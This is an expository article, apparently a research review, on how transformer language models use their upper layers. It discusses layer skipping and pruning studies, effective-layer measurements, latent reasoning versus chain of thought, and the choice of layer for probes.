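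In the skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found the upper layers about as important for current predictions as the lower layers. They also found that deeper models performed better across 132 base models on a public leaderboard (p < 0.0001), even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the feed-forward parts. The models differ in many other respects, including their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Deeper models also have more layers below the shift, and these could be responsible for the improvement.

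*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compares models that differ only in their number of layers. The researchers replaced each layer with the linear map that best imitated it, and counted the layer as effective if this raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
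| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Going from 12 to 32 layers added only six effective layers and improved perplexity modestly. But the threshold for counting a layer as effective is high. A 10% rise in the 32-layer model's loss would raise its perplexity from 13.47 to about 17.5, an increase far larger than the difference between the 12-layer and 32-layer models, so a layer can fall below the threshold and still be well worth having. The test also counts a layer as ineffective if a linear map can replace it, even though the model may need what that layer computes.

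The case that upper layers are wasted is stronger when adding layers means making each one narrower. At a fixed 1.2 billion parameters, going from 16 to 32 layers lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks by half a point. A combination of changes, including longer training texts, stronger weight decay and feed-forward parts that use only some of their weights for each token, then brought the 32-layer model to more than four points above the 16-layer one. This shows that the additional layers could be useful but had been badly used before the changes.

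*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* calls models' use of depth "inefficient yet robust". In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most of the layers between them turned it by similar, much smaller angles. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If these layers mainly average out one another's errors, removing any one of them does the model little harm.

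How much harm removing a layer does depends on the test. Sun and colleagues removed layers one at a time from models such as Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen 3. For many layers beyond the 18th, removal made little difference to scores on MMLU, where the model only has to choose among given answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on tasks where they have to write the answer. Removing certain single layers caused severe losses on GSM8K and on programming problems, while performance on summarising news articles was mostly robust.

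Many of the maths failures were errors in simple arithmetic, which appeared after middle layers were removed from Llama or deeper layers from Qwen. Accuracy also fell in a version of the arithmetic test that required no generation, so the damage wasn't limited to the model's ability to write out a solution. Similarly, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that removing layers affected performance on a maths test across more of Llama 3.1 8B than it did on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language.

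Pruning removes a layer at every position, so these results can't separate the layer's work for the current token from its work for later ones. Experiments that stop processing the prompt partway up the layers do separate the two, and they suggest that the waste is at prompt positions. The model's predictions at most of these positions go unused, and the top quarter or third of the layers can often be skipped there with little loss in performance. The same layers are needed at the positions where the model generates text.

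Upper layers might also be able to do more than they do now. The best model that Kapl and colleagues grew during training beat the standard one on maths word problems, though not at predicting ordinary text. Further training on mathematical web pages narrowed its lead from 4.8 points to 1.3, so better data can replace some of the benefit of growing the model. Among their smaller models, with 360 million parameters, the same training instead widened one grown model's lead from 0.7 points (4.4% against 3.7%) to 5.3 (13.4% against 8.1%).

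Csordás and colleagues suspect that the width of the residual stream is a bottleneck. If the upper layers work independently of one another, the stream must hold everything they need at the same time. *LayerRoPE* (2026) offers some support. Standard pre-normalised models stopped improving after 256 layers, and models with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96. Models using the paper's own method, which widens the stream instead of damping it, kept improving almost up to 512 layers, though the result at that depth comes from a single training run.

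### Carrying a result forward

Later positions can make little use of a result that first appears near the top of a column, because few layers remain that can read it through attention. Chain of thought avoids this limit by writing the result as a token, which every layer in the next column can use.

As further advantages, Csordás and colleagues note that training texts can show the model what the intermediate steps should look like, and that turning a state into a definite token removes noise. But a token holds much less than a state. People also tend to leave out easy steps when they write, so a model trained on their texts may not learn to write out a step it needs.

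Latent reasoning is meant to avoid these limits by having the model continue computing in its internal states without producing a token at each step. One approach runs the same layers repeatedly on one position before predicting. Csordás and colleagues argue that its prospects depend on the cause of the shift. More passes through the layers might help if the architecture is responsible, but they won't if the pretraining objective keeps models from using more depth on harder problems.

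Their own results partly support both views. MoEUT, which reuses weights in this way, used more of its depth under the ordinary objective, but its accuracy rose from 36% to 63% only when it no longer had to predict the question. Both the architecture and the objective may need to change. Anokhin and colleagues tested recurrence from one token to the next, so their savings in depth don't necessarily apply to repeated passes at one position. Recurrence between tokens also slows training because the model has to process each text in order.

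### Choosing a layer to probe

The shift also matters to researchers who use probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's states. Lys and colleagues found that states come to resemble the next token in the upper layers. A probe at the position of "Garden" might therefore identify the building in a middle layer but mostly detect signs of the next word, "is", near the top. If a probe near the top fails to detect the building, the model may still have recorded it in a lower layer, where later positions can read it.

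Csordás and colleagues cite Skean and colleagues, who found that states from intermediate layers often work better than final ones for tasks other than next-token prediction. No single layer is right for every token, because states come to resemble the next token at different depths, even within one sentence. A probe trained on one layer can therefore pick up the current word at some positions and a prediction at others. Training probes at several depths would reveal this.
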